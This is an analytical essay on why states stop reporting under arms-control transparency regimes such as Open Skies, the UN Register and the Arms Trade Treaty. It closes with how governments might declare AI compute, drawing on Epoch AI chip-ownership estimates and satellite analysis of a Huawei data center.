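Governments can rarely approve a binding commitment in ten days, and these ten included Christmas, so Russia probably did not expect them to accept. By then it had also stopped making flights and introduced quarantine rules that made it practically impossible for foreign teams to visit on time. Vladimir Putin had said on 17 December that Russia could not allow NATO members to fly over it and "make everything available to our US partners". This suggests he did not think any assurances would be reliable.

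Russia was still willing to reconsider if the United States came back. A US return was at least possible, because Biden had condemned the withdrawal during his campaign. But rejoining would normally have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and on 31 March the State Department told allies that returning to a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". A few days later, the Air Force confirmed that it planned to retire its two observation aircraft. On 27 May the United States told Russia that it would not rejoin.

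In 2021, Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia gave formal notice on 18 June and left the treaty on 18 December. Rammer (2021), in *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*, quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying this chapter was "closed forever".

It is hard to know whether Russia would have stayed if the United States had. Russia had restricted flights for years and invaded Ukraine two months after withdrawing, so it may have welcomed an excuse to keep foreign aircraft out. But it had also invested in new observation aircraft and took part in the October 2020 talks on the following year's flights. The American exit at least gave Russia a new and reasonable argument for leaving. It also left Russia with less to lose, because Russia could no longer fly over the United States.

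### The 32 members that stayed

The treaty remains in force, but it no longer covers the territory that most members wanted to see. Almost a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus. At the treaty's fifth review conference, in October 2025, a Belarusian diplomat said that the two withdrawals had reduced the area it covers by 80 per cent, according to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. That figure seems too high, because the treaty still covers Canada and Greenland. The loss is nearer 60 per cent by land area.

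Belarus stayed in the treaty but cannot really use it. It had relied on Russian aircraft and had no airfields or trained staff for observation flights. It asked Germany and Romania about leasing an aircraft, and says they replied that talks were impossible under current political and military conditions. This is understandable, because Russia had used Belarus to invade Ukraine. But it also leaves the other members with little chance of flying over the only Russian ally still in the treaty.

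Graef expected members to turn their attention to Belarus, Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Belarus did not plan to make or receive any flights in 2022, and the war has since made routine flights over Ukraine impractical. NATO members still have little reason to inspect each other. The flight over Bosnia in July 2025 therefore seems fairly typical of the remaining flights. It was well run, but none of the visitors regarded Bosnia as a threat.

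The number of usable aircraft has also fallen. In late 2021, eight states had certified aircraft with sensors, although Bulgaria had stopped flying its own. By July 2025, according to EMAD, treaty members were operating three aircraft, from Romania, Germany and Turkey, and the Turkish one still used photographic film.

Total flight numbers for 2022–26 are hard to find. From 2002 to 2020, members made more than 1,500 flights, or roughly 80 a year. For 2025, a German government report to the Bundestag counts only the 12 multinational observation and training flights in which Germany took part, so it shows that the treaty is still working but not how much members use it.

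The members also continue to meet, and the consultative commission held sessions in April, July and October 2025. *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna* (Karimkhanov, 2025) reports talks on better procedures and technical standards for the flights. The talks may help preserve skills and equipment in case Russia returns, but they do little for transparency in the meantime.

### Had satellites made the flights redundant?

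Some critics thought losing the treaty mattered little because satellites could do the same job. In 2004, Dunay and colleagues could still answer that the treaty's cameras were sharper, since the best commercial satellites had a resolution of only 60 centimetres. By 2020, Davis notes, military and commercial satellites could often match or beat the treaty's images. Satellites can also photograph a state without its permission and without formal notice.

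Aircraft can fly below cloud and photograph a site from the side, and a crew can choose its route instead of waiting for a satellite to pass overhead. These technical advantages are probably too small to justify a treaty on their own, especially for a country with as many satellites as the United States.

The stronger European argument was that governments could trust and use treaty images more easily than images from one country's satellites. If one government publishes a satellite image, others may suspect that it has altered the picture. It may also be reluctant to publish, because the image could reveal how good its satellites are. Treaty flights carry officers from both sides, and both governments receive the same images, so the observed state cannot easily call them fake. Kertysova and Graef add that commercial images can be digitally manipulated, whereas treaty members can trace a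 treaty image from the camera onwards.

This argument is sound, but it applies only when governments disagree about what is on the ground. Before the 2022 invasion, satellite images had already shown Russian troops near Ukraine, and the main question was what they would do. Photographs from treaty flights would have shown the same troops without resolving that question. Governments have also rarely published the exact routes of their flights, so members have shared the evidence with each other more than with the public.

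The flights also brought officers from rival armed forces together. During Russia's first flight over Canada, in 2004, the hosts took their visitors on a bus tour of Ottawa. Satellites cannot provide such contact, but it did not prevent either withdrawal.

Russia has far fewer imaging satellites than the United States, so the flights were worth relatively more to it. Some American officials may have seen this as a reason to leave, but it also gave Russia a reason to keep accepting flights over its own territory. Russia's worry about leaked data is a little puzzling, because the United States could already photograph Russia from space and would probably have learned little new from copies of its allies' pictures. Russia seems to have objected mainly to remaining open to flights by America's allies when it could no longer fly over the United States.

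## Why states stop reporting, and what a legal duty changes

The reasons governments give for no longer reporting are often convenient ones, so testing each possible explanation against the cases is more useful. None of the common explanations fits all three regimes. Many small states seem to stop because reporting takes some effort and brings them little, while large states have more often left over a dispute with a particular rival. A legal duty probably increases reporting, but many states ignore it.

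### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative burden | Poor states report least, and easier procedures bring in more reports | UN Register: officials in South East Asia complained of short deadlines | Vienna Document: 54 of 57 members sent a much longer file for 2023 |
| Little visible use of the data | States with least at stake drop out first, without protest | UN Register: most nil reports disappeared | Open Skies: the United States and Russia left while members were still using the images |
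| Loss of reciprocity | When one state leaves, its rivals soon follow | Open Skies: Russia followed the United States | Vienna Document: the other members kept sending data after Russia stopped |
| Worsening relations | Rivals stop at about the same time, after a crisis | Vienna Document: Russia refused to send data during its war with Ukraine | UN Register: Russia and Ukraine both kept reporting after 2014 |
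| Fear of exposing weakness | States share trade figures more readily than stocks and locations | UN Register: far more states report transfers than holdings | Vienna Document: rivals shared the locations of their units for three decades |

### Burden and neglect

The best evidence for administrative burden as a reason states don't report comes from Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar (2020). *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls* compares three public instruments that request nearly the same figures: the UN Register, the annual report under the Arms Trade Treaty, and an exchange in which OSCE members publish their Register reports. For 2016–18, 86 per cent of low-income states reported to none of them, compared with 22 per cent of high-income states.

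Poor states presumably also trade fewer major weapons, so some of them may have seen no point in reporting. The burden of reporting does not explain the decline in rich countries very well either. The number of high-income states with a Register report available online fell from 40 for 2013 to 22 for 2018, although these governments almost certainly still had the capacity to report. For 2018, 17 states shared their Register report with the OSCE but, as far as public records show, did not send it to the Register. They had already prepared the report and shared it, so neglect seems a better explanation than burden or secrecy.

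Some capable governments have also become less open. France, Italy, Norway and Sweden once led in publishing data on arms exports but now publish less, according to a tracking tool cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*.

Small conveniences seem to matter. By ticking a box, a state can let UNODA reuse its Arms Trade Treaty report for the Register. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation from the treaty's secretariat, shows that 41 parties allowed this for 2025. The Register had 72 reports for that year, so more than half probably arrived this way, which may explain much of the recent recovery in reporting.

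### Little visible use

A government that never sees anyone use its report has little reason to send another. The effect should be strongest among states with no arms trade, because their reports contain no figures to use. Such nil reports made up just over half of all Register reports in 2007, but 14 per cent of the 36 reports that Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar could find for 2018.

| | 2007 | Reports on 2018 | Change |
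|---|---|---|---|
| Nil reports | About 60 | About 5 | −92% |
| Reports listing transfers | About 53 | About 31 | −42% |

The 2018 figures may be somewhat low, because UNODA did not make every report available online. For 2017 it counted 60 reports, but the public could find only 52. After its old database went offline in mid-2019, some of the reports it had held did not appear in the new one. Some of the missing reports may have been rolling nil reports. Even so, a government that looked for its own report might not have found it, which could have discouraged it from sending the next one.

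A related complaint is that the Register covers the wrong weapons. Many governments in Africa and the Americas worry more about illegal small arms than about tanks. The UN strengthened its request for figures on small arms partly to meet this concern, but Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found no meaningful effect on the decline in reporting. States that call an instrument irrelevant may still not report after it is changed to address their complaint.

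### Rivalry and reciprocity

Participation in the Register has been particularly low in regions with international tension and conflict, according to SIPRI (2019). In the Middle East, 13 of 15 states reported no transfers to any of the three instruments for 2016–18.

Hostility does not always stop states from reporting. Russia and Ukraine both reported their transfers for 2016, 2017 and 2018, after Russia had seized Crimea. Greece and Turkey, long-standing rivals, also reported for all three years. The kind of information probably matters here. An enemy learns much less from figures on last year's trade than from the list of units and bases that Russia and Ukraine were supposed to exchange under the Vienna Document. Reporting to the Register as a whole also began to decline after 2006, well before relations between Russia and the West broke down, so that breakdown cannot have started the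 decline.

Reciprocity seems to matter most where states can deny each other access, as the United States did to Russia by leaving Open Skies. The Register is public, so a state that stops reporting in retaliation can still read its rivals' reports. China reported for five years and then sent only one report in the next decade, yet reporting to the Register peaked during that decade, with 124 reports for 2001.

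The Vienna Document falls between these cases. Its members could have excluded Russia from the data exchange, but most did not, perhaps partly to show that they were still keeping their own commitments.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Fear of exposing weakness has the most developed theory behind it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why rivals spend so much on weapons when an agreement to buy fewer could leave both of them better off. Their argument has five steps:

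1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals who held back could share the savings.
2. Each rival would be tempted to cheat in secret. An agreement will hold only if the other side is likely enough to detect cheating in time to respond.
3. A state can sometimes detect cheating with its own satellites and spies. Where it cannot, its rival has to help by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting information.
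4. This help also reveals other things, such as where the rival's forces are weak. The information could be useful in a war or an arms race.
5. If it is useful enough, the state that receives it will do better by exploiting it than by keeping to the agreement. Its rival can foresee this and will refuse to open up.

An agreement is therefore possible only if:

least openness needed to deter cheating ≤ most openness that is safe

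Coe and Vaynman measure openness by the chance that one state will detect the other's secret arming in a given period. Suppose state A needs a 60 per cent chance of detection each year before it will sign, and its own satellites give it 30 per cent. State B could safely admit enough inspectors to raise this to 50 per cent, but any more would reveal too much about its defences, so the two cannot agree. They could agree if better satellites alone gave A a 60 per cent chance, or if new inspection methods revealed fewer secrets, so that B could safely accept 70 per cent.

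The theory also implies that the military value of what openness reveals, rather than the temptation to cheat, ultimately prevents agreement. If openness revealed nothing of military value, B could always accept enough monitoring to satisfy A, however much B stood to gain by cheating.

#### The historical cases

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could count them without inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to check because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly serve military purposes. Limits on them would have required inspectors, which Britain did not want. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. A year later its political head spoke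 of the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers also feared that if France saw these shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

A state may refuse scrutiny for reasons other than hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was mainly protecting himself.

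Negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s show how the trade-off can be reduced. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks, it proposed close inspection of only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass its armed forces more than weaken them, and the two sides reached an agreement.

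These cases show that governments often worried about the trade-off, but they are weaker evidence that it was the main obstacle, because governments usually had several reasons for refusing. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming over the past two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the figure does not show that the trade-off caused that share of arming.

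#### Rival explanations

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) instead blames opposed aims, arguing that Russia and China want to overturn the order the United States is trying to preserve, which makes meaningful agreements with them impossible. Coe and Vaynman also assume that rivals have conflicting aims, but conclude that neither side needs to trust the other's intentions if monitoring is good enough. The missile agreement of the 1980s supports their conclusion, since the superpowers reached it even though their aims were hardly compatible.

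A more modest objection is that monitoring matters only once both sides want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides must first be open to a deal in principle, which they do not seem to be today. This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's theory but makes it less useful for explaining particular failures. Better monitoring would have done little to keep the United States in Open Skies in 2020, when the Trump administration was determined to leave.

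Vaynman has since extended this line of work to technology with both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the problem that states want to limit costly military competition without restricting valuable civilian uses.

#### From limits to reports

The theory concerns agreements that limit weapons. Since transparency regimes impose no limits, a state that reports its stocks does not get its rival's restraint in return and has less reason to risk exposure. Coe and Vaynman treat voluntary reports as one form of monitoring and warn that others may infer more from them than the reporting state meant to reveal. They also assume that states already disclose whatever it helps them to disclose. If so, a voluntary regime should mostly attract information that is harmless to the state that provides it.

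The Register broadly fits this prediction. An exporter reports more about its customers' new weapons than about its own forces, so its reports should be easier to share. Carneiro's *From the United Nations Arms Register to an Arms Trade Treaty* finds that, for the years 1992–2006, the top 20 exporters sent an average of 13.7 of a possible 15 reports, while the top 20 importers sent 8.7. Carneiro suggests that some exporters report because it is good for business.

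The Vienna Document is harder to explain this way, because its members gave potential enemies detailed data on their forces every year. They may have been willing to do so because the largest military powers could already see most of this by satellite, so their rivals gave away little by declaring it in peacetime. War then made disclosure much riskier. If so, the theory explains why Russia and Ukraine stopped exchanging data better than it explains the three decades of exchange before that.

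### What a legal duty changes

If states stop reporting because nothing obliges them to continue, a treaty should help. Several instruments allow a rough comparison.

| Instrument | Legal status | What states report | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | Voluntary | Arms transfers | 75 reports in 2025, from 39% of UN members |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Binding | Arms transfers, on nearly the same form | 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025, or 61% |
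| Inter-American transparency convention | Binding | Arms acquisitions and exports | Eight of 17 parties had ever reported by 2020; no public record of acquisition reports after 2015 |
| Kinshasa Convention in Central Africa | Binding | A yearly report to the UN Register | None of its eight parties reported for 2016–18 |
| UN small-arms programme | Voluntary | Laws and controls on small arms, every two years | 120 reports in 2018; 83 in 2026 |

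#### The same governments, with and without a duty

The best evidence that a legal duty helps comes from governments that were asked for both a mandatory and a voluntary report. For 2018, 92 states had to report under the Arms Trade Treaty. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found that 61 of them (66 per cent) did so, and that 33 of those 61 sent nothing to the voluntary Register. Their country lists show that only 28 of the 92 (30 per cent) reported to the Register, even though the two reports contain nearly the same information.

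This comparison is useful because it covers the same states in the same year, but it probably overstates the effect. Some governments may have treated the treaty report as a replacement for the Register report, in which case the duty only changed where they reported. At least one of the three instruments received a report from 74 states for 2016, 75 for 2017 and 74 for 2018. Over the same period, the number of states that owed a treaty report rose from 75 to 92. If the duty had a large effect on states that would not otherwise have reported, the number reporting should have risen too.

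#### The effect of newer treaty members

Reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty has fallen. By the first treaty conference after each reporting year, the reporting rate was 72 per cent for 2015 and 61 per cent for 2025, a fall of 11 percentage points, with lows of 54 per cent for 2017 and 2020. Including later reports raises the 2015 rate to 87 per cent and makes the fall look like 26 points, but states have had ten years to send late reports for 2015.

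Newer members explain much of the decline. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives a rate of 68 per cent for 2024 as of March this year. Among the 61 states that had already owed a report for 2015, the rate was 83 per cent. About 77 of the 113 reports due had therefore arrived, some 51 of them from the original group. That leaves about 26 reports from the 52 newer members:

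26 ÷ 52 = 50%

The early members have remained fairly reliable. By October 2025, 49 of the 53 states that reported for 2015 had also reported for 2023, according to *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025). Another 23 states had never sent a report they owed. Of the 41 states whose 2024 reports were still missing, 26 were among the world's least developed countries, small island states or both. Many newer members also lack established systems for controlling arms transfers, so their officials may have no ready source for the figures they are required to report.

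France's 2024 report was also missing at that point. France is a large exporter with plenty of officials, so limited capacity is not always a convincing excuse.

#### Reports that the public cannot read

The treaty lets members restrict their reports to other members. They withheld 8 per cent of reports from the public for 2015, 35 per cent for 2020 (the peak) and 30 per cent for 2025. These percentages imply about 49 public reports for 2015 and about the same number so far for 2025, even though new members had almost doubled the number of states required to report.

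Restricted reports are still useful to other governments, which can read them. Restricting a report also doesn't always mean that a state wants to keep its contents secret. Of the 12 states that restricted a treaty report for 2016–18, six published a report for the same year through the Register or the OSCE. Greece did this for both 2017 and 2018. Its officials may have ticked the wrong box, or different offices may have made different choices.

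#### Binding duties that states ignored

The Inter-American convention, which entered into force in 2002, was in some ways more ambitious than the Arms Trade Treaty because it also covers weapons that states buy from their own industries. The United States, by far the largest military spender in the region, signed but never ratified it. In 2020 Wezeman and colleagues found no public record of any party reporting an acquisition since 2015, although officials still held activities related to the convention in 2018.

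A voluntary exchange in the same region ended similarly. Since 1996 the Organization of American States has asked its members to send it their Register reports. Eight did so for 2010, four for 2011, two for 2012 and none for later years. The convention's legal force thus kept public reporting going only about two years longer.

Fourteen of the 15 states in the West African bloc ECOWAS ratified a 2006 convention that requires yearly reports on small-arms purchases, but by 2020 the bloc had not set up a public reporting system.

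One difference from the Arms Trade Treaty may be follow-up. That treaty's secretariat publishes a list of overdue reports, its members discuss reporting rates every year, and donors pay for training. These efforts might explain its better reporting record, though its different membership might too. Not all of the efforts have succeeded, and only six of the 72 treaty reports for 2025 came through the secretariat's online reporting tool.

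#### A voluntary programme that did well for a while

The UN's 2001 small-arms programme shows that a voluntary request for reports can match the response rate of a binding one. In 2018, 120 states reported, or 62 per cent of UN members. Among low-income states, the rate rose from 30 per cent in 2014 to 53 per cent in 2018. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar suggest that a simpler form and EU-funded regional workshops helped. By 2026 the number of reports had fallen to 83, although late reports may still raise it. The fall could mean that gains from such help fade, but the totals alone cannot show why states stopped reporting.

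The small-arms reports are also less sensitive than figures on major weapons, because they describe laws and procedures and reveal little about military strength. Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia all reported to the programme at least once in 2014–19, but none reported major arms transfers to the Register for 2016–18. They clearly had officials who could complete a UN form, so their failure to report transfers looks like a choice. That is better evidence of political objections or military secrecy than of the burden of reporting.

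### Why the causes are hard to separate

Democracies report more than other states, but democracy may not be the reason. In 2008 Carneiro counted how many Register reports each state had sent for 1992–2006, out of a possible 15.

| Type of state | Number of states | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Established democracies | 36 | 12.8 |
| Newer democracies | 47 | 9.9 |
| Non-democracies and unstable democracies | 106 | 5.7 |

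Carneiro argues that democratic governments are used to disclosing information at home and that authoritarian ones often depend on military secrecy. Both claims are plausible, but the figures are simple averages that don't adjust for wealth, region or the size of a state's arms trade, and many established democracies are rich European countries whose allies also report.

The categories are also rough. They rely on ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses political rights, and states it rated "partly free" throughout the period count as newer democracies. Russia and Ukraine reported every year even though Carneiro classed them as non-democracies. Carneiro calls such states "false positives" and says they report for commercial reasons. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because the same explanation could be given for any authoritarian state that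 reports.

States also choose which treaties to join. For 2018, eight of the roughly 100 UN members without a duty to report under the Arms Trade Treaty reported to the Register, compared with 30 per cent of those with one. Reporting to the Register was voluntary for both groups, so the treaty's members were probably more willing to report in the first place, although it also helped that they had to collect the figures anyway. A treaty that obliged unwilling states to report would not necessarily get the same results from them, and they would be unlikely to join it.

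The three arms regimes are also not independent tests. Russia took part in all of them, and the war in Ukraine affected several agreements at once. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023, weeks after refusing to send its Vienna Document data. The two decisions are largely the same event, so they provide little separate evidence about how transparency regimes fail.

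The war cannot explain all of the decline, however, because much of it came earlier. The Register had been declining since 2007, public reporting under the Inter-American convention had stopped by 2016, and both major powers had left Open Skies before February 2022. The war also does not seem to have led members of the Arms Trade Treaty to withhold more of their reports from the public. They withheld 34 per cent of reports for 2021, 33 per cent for 2022, and a slightly smaller share since.

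## What a state could declare about its AI compute, and what others can already count

A form for declaring AI compute would be harder to design than the UN Register's, because governments can rent computing power as well as own it and because chips change much faster than tanks. Outsiders can already estimate who owns most of the world's AI chips, but they count companies' chips far better than governments'. A state's own declaration would therefore add the most information about the government's chips.

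### Proposals that involve declaring compute

Most published proposals treat declarations as a first step towards enforcing limits on AI, not as a way to build confidence. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans until it can be made safe.

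Scher and colleagues propose a binding treaty led by the United States and China. Members would find existing chips through mandatory reporting, intelligence work, records of power use and surprise inspections, among other methods. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have constant physical access. The United States and China could also verify compliance independently. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. The treaty would cover both private and state-owned chips, so state compute would be a small part of what members reported.

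Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared this draft with seven other proposals. Of the eight, seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and five would require reports on how operators use their chips. Half of the proposals are studies of how to verify an agreement, whatever its exact terms. Three of these studies are from 2025, by Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart.

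In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, most existing chips would enter through declarations that states make when they join. Other states would then search for anything left out. If they could not find hidden sites, they would be monitoring only the compute that members chose to show, and selective reporting would again be a problem, even with far more inspectors than the Vienna Document has.

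In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would work through national regulators. Companies would report to their own government on how their data centres were used, and the agency would check whether each country's rules were good enough. Countries that failed the check would not be allowed to import advanced chips.

The voluntary proposals mostly concern military AI in general. In Puscas's UNIDIR work on confidence-building measures, states would share information and largely take each other's word for it. Such exchanges suit policies and doctrine better than chip counts, but states could add a figure for compute.

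| Proposal | Legal status | What states or companies declare | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Binding | All large groups of AI chips, public or private | A coalition led by the United States and China | Inspectors on site, plus each government's own intelligence |
| 2025 verification studies | Depends on the agreement | Chip locations and production; in two of the three, use as well | Depends on the agreement | Inspectors, devices on or near the chips, satellites |
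| Belfield's agency | A condition for importing advanced chips | Use of data centres | National regulators | The international agency reviews each national system |
| Exchanges on military AI | Voluntary or politically binding | Whatever the participants agree | The other participants | Usually nobody, beyond national technical means |

A close equivalent of the UN Register would be a yearly, voluntary figure for state compute, and none of these proposals matches that. The binding ones go much further, and most of the voluntary ones do not involve reporting quantities.

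### Whose chips count as the state's

Suppose a government has the use of these chips, measured in H100-equivalents:

- 12,000 in a national laboratory that runs both weapons simulations and climate models
- 20,000 that its defence ministry has reserved from a private cloud company at home
- 3,000 that one of its agencies rents in an allied country
- 25,000 that belong to a telecoms company in which the state holds 60 per cent of the shares

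Its total depends on the rule it follows.

| Rule | Total to declare |
|---|---|
| Chips that government bodies own | 12,000 |
| Chips they own or have reserved, on national territory | 32,000 |
| Chips they own or have reserved, anywhere | 35,000 |
| The same, plus chips of companies with a state majority | 60,000 |

A state could honestly report any of the four figures, though the largest is five times the smallest. Without a common rule, a rival could not tell whether a low figure reflected a small stock or a narrow definition.

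Rented chips are the hardest to reconcile between a state's declaration and outside counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI, counts rented chips as the cloud company's. A ministry's reserved capacity would therefore be listed under Amazon or Microsoft, and the ministry's declaration would disagree with the database even if both were right. The overlap could also be useful, because a cloud company's home government could report capacity rented to foreign states, which would work like mirror reporting in the UN Register.

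Because chips can be rented, the date of the count also matters more for them than for a tank brigade, which is much less likely to be gone by the next count. A ministry might rent 24,000 chips in March and none for the rest of the year. On 1 January, the date the Vienna Document uses for holdings, it would have nothing to declare, though its peak for the year would be 24,000 and its monthly average 2,000.

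Counting chips used abroad can substantially change a country's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The estimate excludes foreign chips they use remotely, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts at 1 million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Including this year's figure would nearly double the Chinese total. Most of these users are presumably companies, but a government that rents chips abroad would also have to decide whether to count them.

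Machines used for both military work and other research are harder to declare. El Capitan, for example, belongs to Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, but scientists also use such machines for unclassified research. A state could declare the whole machine as military, divide it by hours of use, or report one total without stating a purpose. Dividing by hours seems the most precise, but it would be the hardest for others to check because it depends on the laboratory's internal records. A single total would give rivals less information, but it would also leave less room for disputes over how the machine is classified.

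Governments also support data centres that they do not own. Nvidia calls such projects outside the United States "sovereign AI", and Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts their share of the company's AI sales in 2025 at around 15 per cent. Most of these data centres seem to belong to companies. A government could therefore present a new data centre as a national achievement and truthfully report that it owned none of the chips.

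### How quickly an H100 category would age

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100 as its reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A 2024 form that named the H100 and similar chips would thus have missed most new purchases within about two years.

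Using the H100 as a unit instead of a category avoids this problem, because officials can convert each new chip at its own rate. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. A fixed threshold still becomes outdated, though. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows 16 H100s but only six B300s, and a standard Nvidia rack with 72 B300s comes to 180 H100-equivalents. As chips get faster, the limit allows fewer of them, which makes it stricter in practice. Negotiators might still reasonably want to lower it, because better software lets a given amount of compute do more.

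The proposals also define their thresholds in different ways. Koopmanschap and Barten list three above which monitoring or licensing would start: 16 H100s, 10¹⁷ calculations a second and 10¹⁸ calculations a second. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, the short, imprecise numbers common in AI work, so the second and third thresholds equal about 50 and 500 H100s. With 16-bit numbers an H100 is half as fast, so the same thresholds would equal about 100 and 1,000.

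China's national figures show how confusing this can be. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites data from a Chinese computing conference that put the country's AI compute at 788 exaflops in June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. An exaflop is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second, so the sum is:

788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1 × 10¹⁵) = about 790,000 H100-equivalents

A reader who assumed 8-bit numbers would get about half that. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives a national target for 2025 of 300 exaflops, but with 32-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, so that is roughly 600 exaflops with 16-bit numbers. The target may also include computers not used for AI.

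The Chinese total is nonetheless broadly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for six months later, so a published national figure can be informative. But the total combines companies' chips with the government's and omits their locations.

### Estimating ownership from sales records

Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

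These figures are probably H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI estimated in April that Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The Chinese share also matches, since 1.12 million is 5.5 per cent of 20.2 million.

"Traced" is a generous word too, because nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI inferred the owners from company accounts and industry research, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

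1. It estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from the maker's revenue and average prices.
2. It divides Nvidia's chips among the largest buyers, using Nvidia's statements about its customers and analysts' estimates of each buyer's share.
3. It checks some of the results against what the buyers say they spend on equipment.
4. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those companies, and all of Huawei's to China.

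For example, if a chipmaker earned $100 billion from chips at an average price of $25,000, it sold about 4 million. A buyer responsible for 20 per cent of that revenue would own about 800,000 of them. Large buyers get discounts, so Epoch AI would raise that estimate by three to six per cent.

Epoch AI does not seem to give a margin of error for the 15.7 million total, but it says that most of its 90 per cent intervals for chip sales span roughly a factor of two, or about 1.5 times in either direction. Adding up the estimates for many owners would normally cancel out some of the errors, but not those the estimates share. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably also overestimated the stocks of most of Nvidia's large customers.

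The uncertainty of an estimate depends heavily on how much a company discloses. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and publishes its power capacity every quarter, owned an estimated 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with an interval of 811,000 to 866,000. The estimate for Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025 ranges from about 300,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its main Chinese total.

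Government holdings are among the least visible in this data. Epoch AI puts the US national laboratories in its "Other" category, along with dozens of small cloud companies, and its "China" category covers all mainland customers, not just the Chinese state. The database tracks owners rather than users, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds separate estimates for some of the largest AI developers. Someone checking a declaration of state compute could use the sales data to reject an impossibly high figure, but would find it much harder to prove that a figure was too low.

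Sales records also do not show where the chips are. Epoch AI has matched only about 15 per cent of the world total to particular data centres, although it limited its search to large ones it could confirm from public sources.

### Counting chips from above

Satellite images can fill part of that gap. Epoch AI's study of a site in Inner Mongolia, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), shows how analysts use such images to estimate the number of chips. Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They counted and measured the units on the roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use.

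Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site with three zones of almost identical buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers, so Epoch AI concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings have a capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of them were already running, and Epoch AI puts the capacity of those three at 170 megawatts.

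The images could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred that from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after their sale. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, so the newer chips alone make up:

105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800 H100-equivalents

With the older chips, the total is about 81,000 (90 per cent interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to raise Horinger's total to 104,000 this month.

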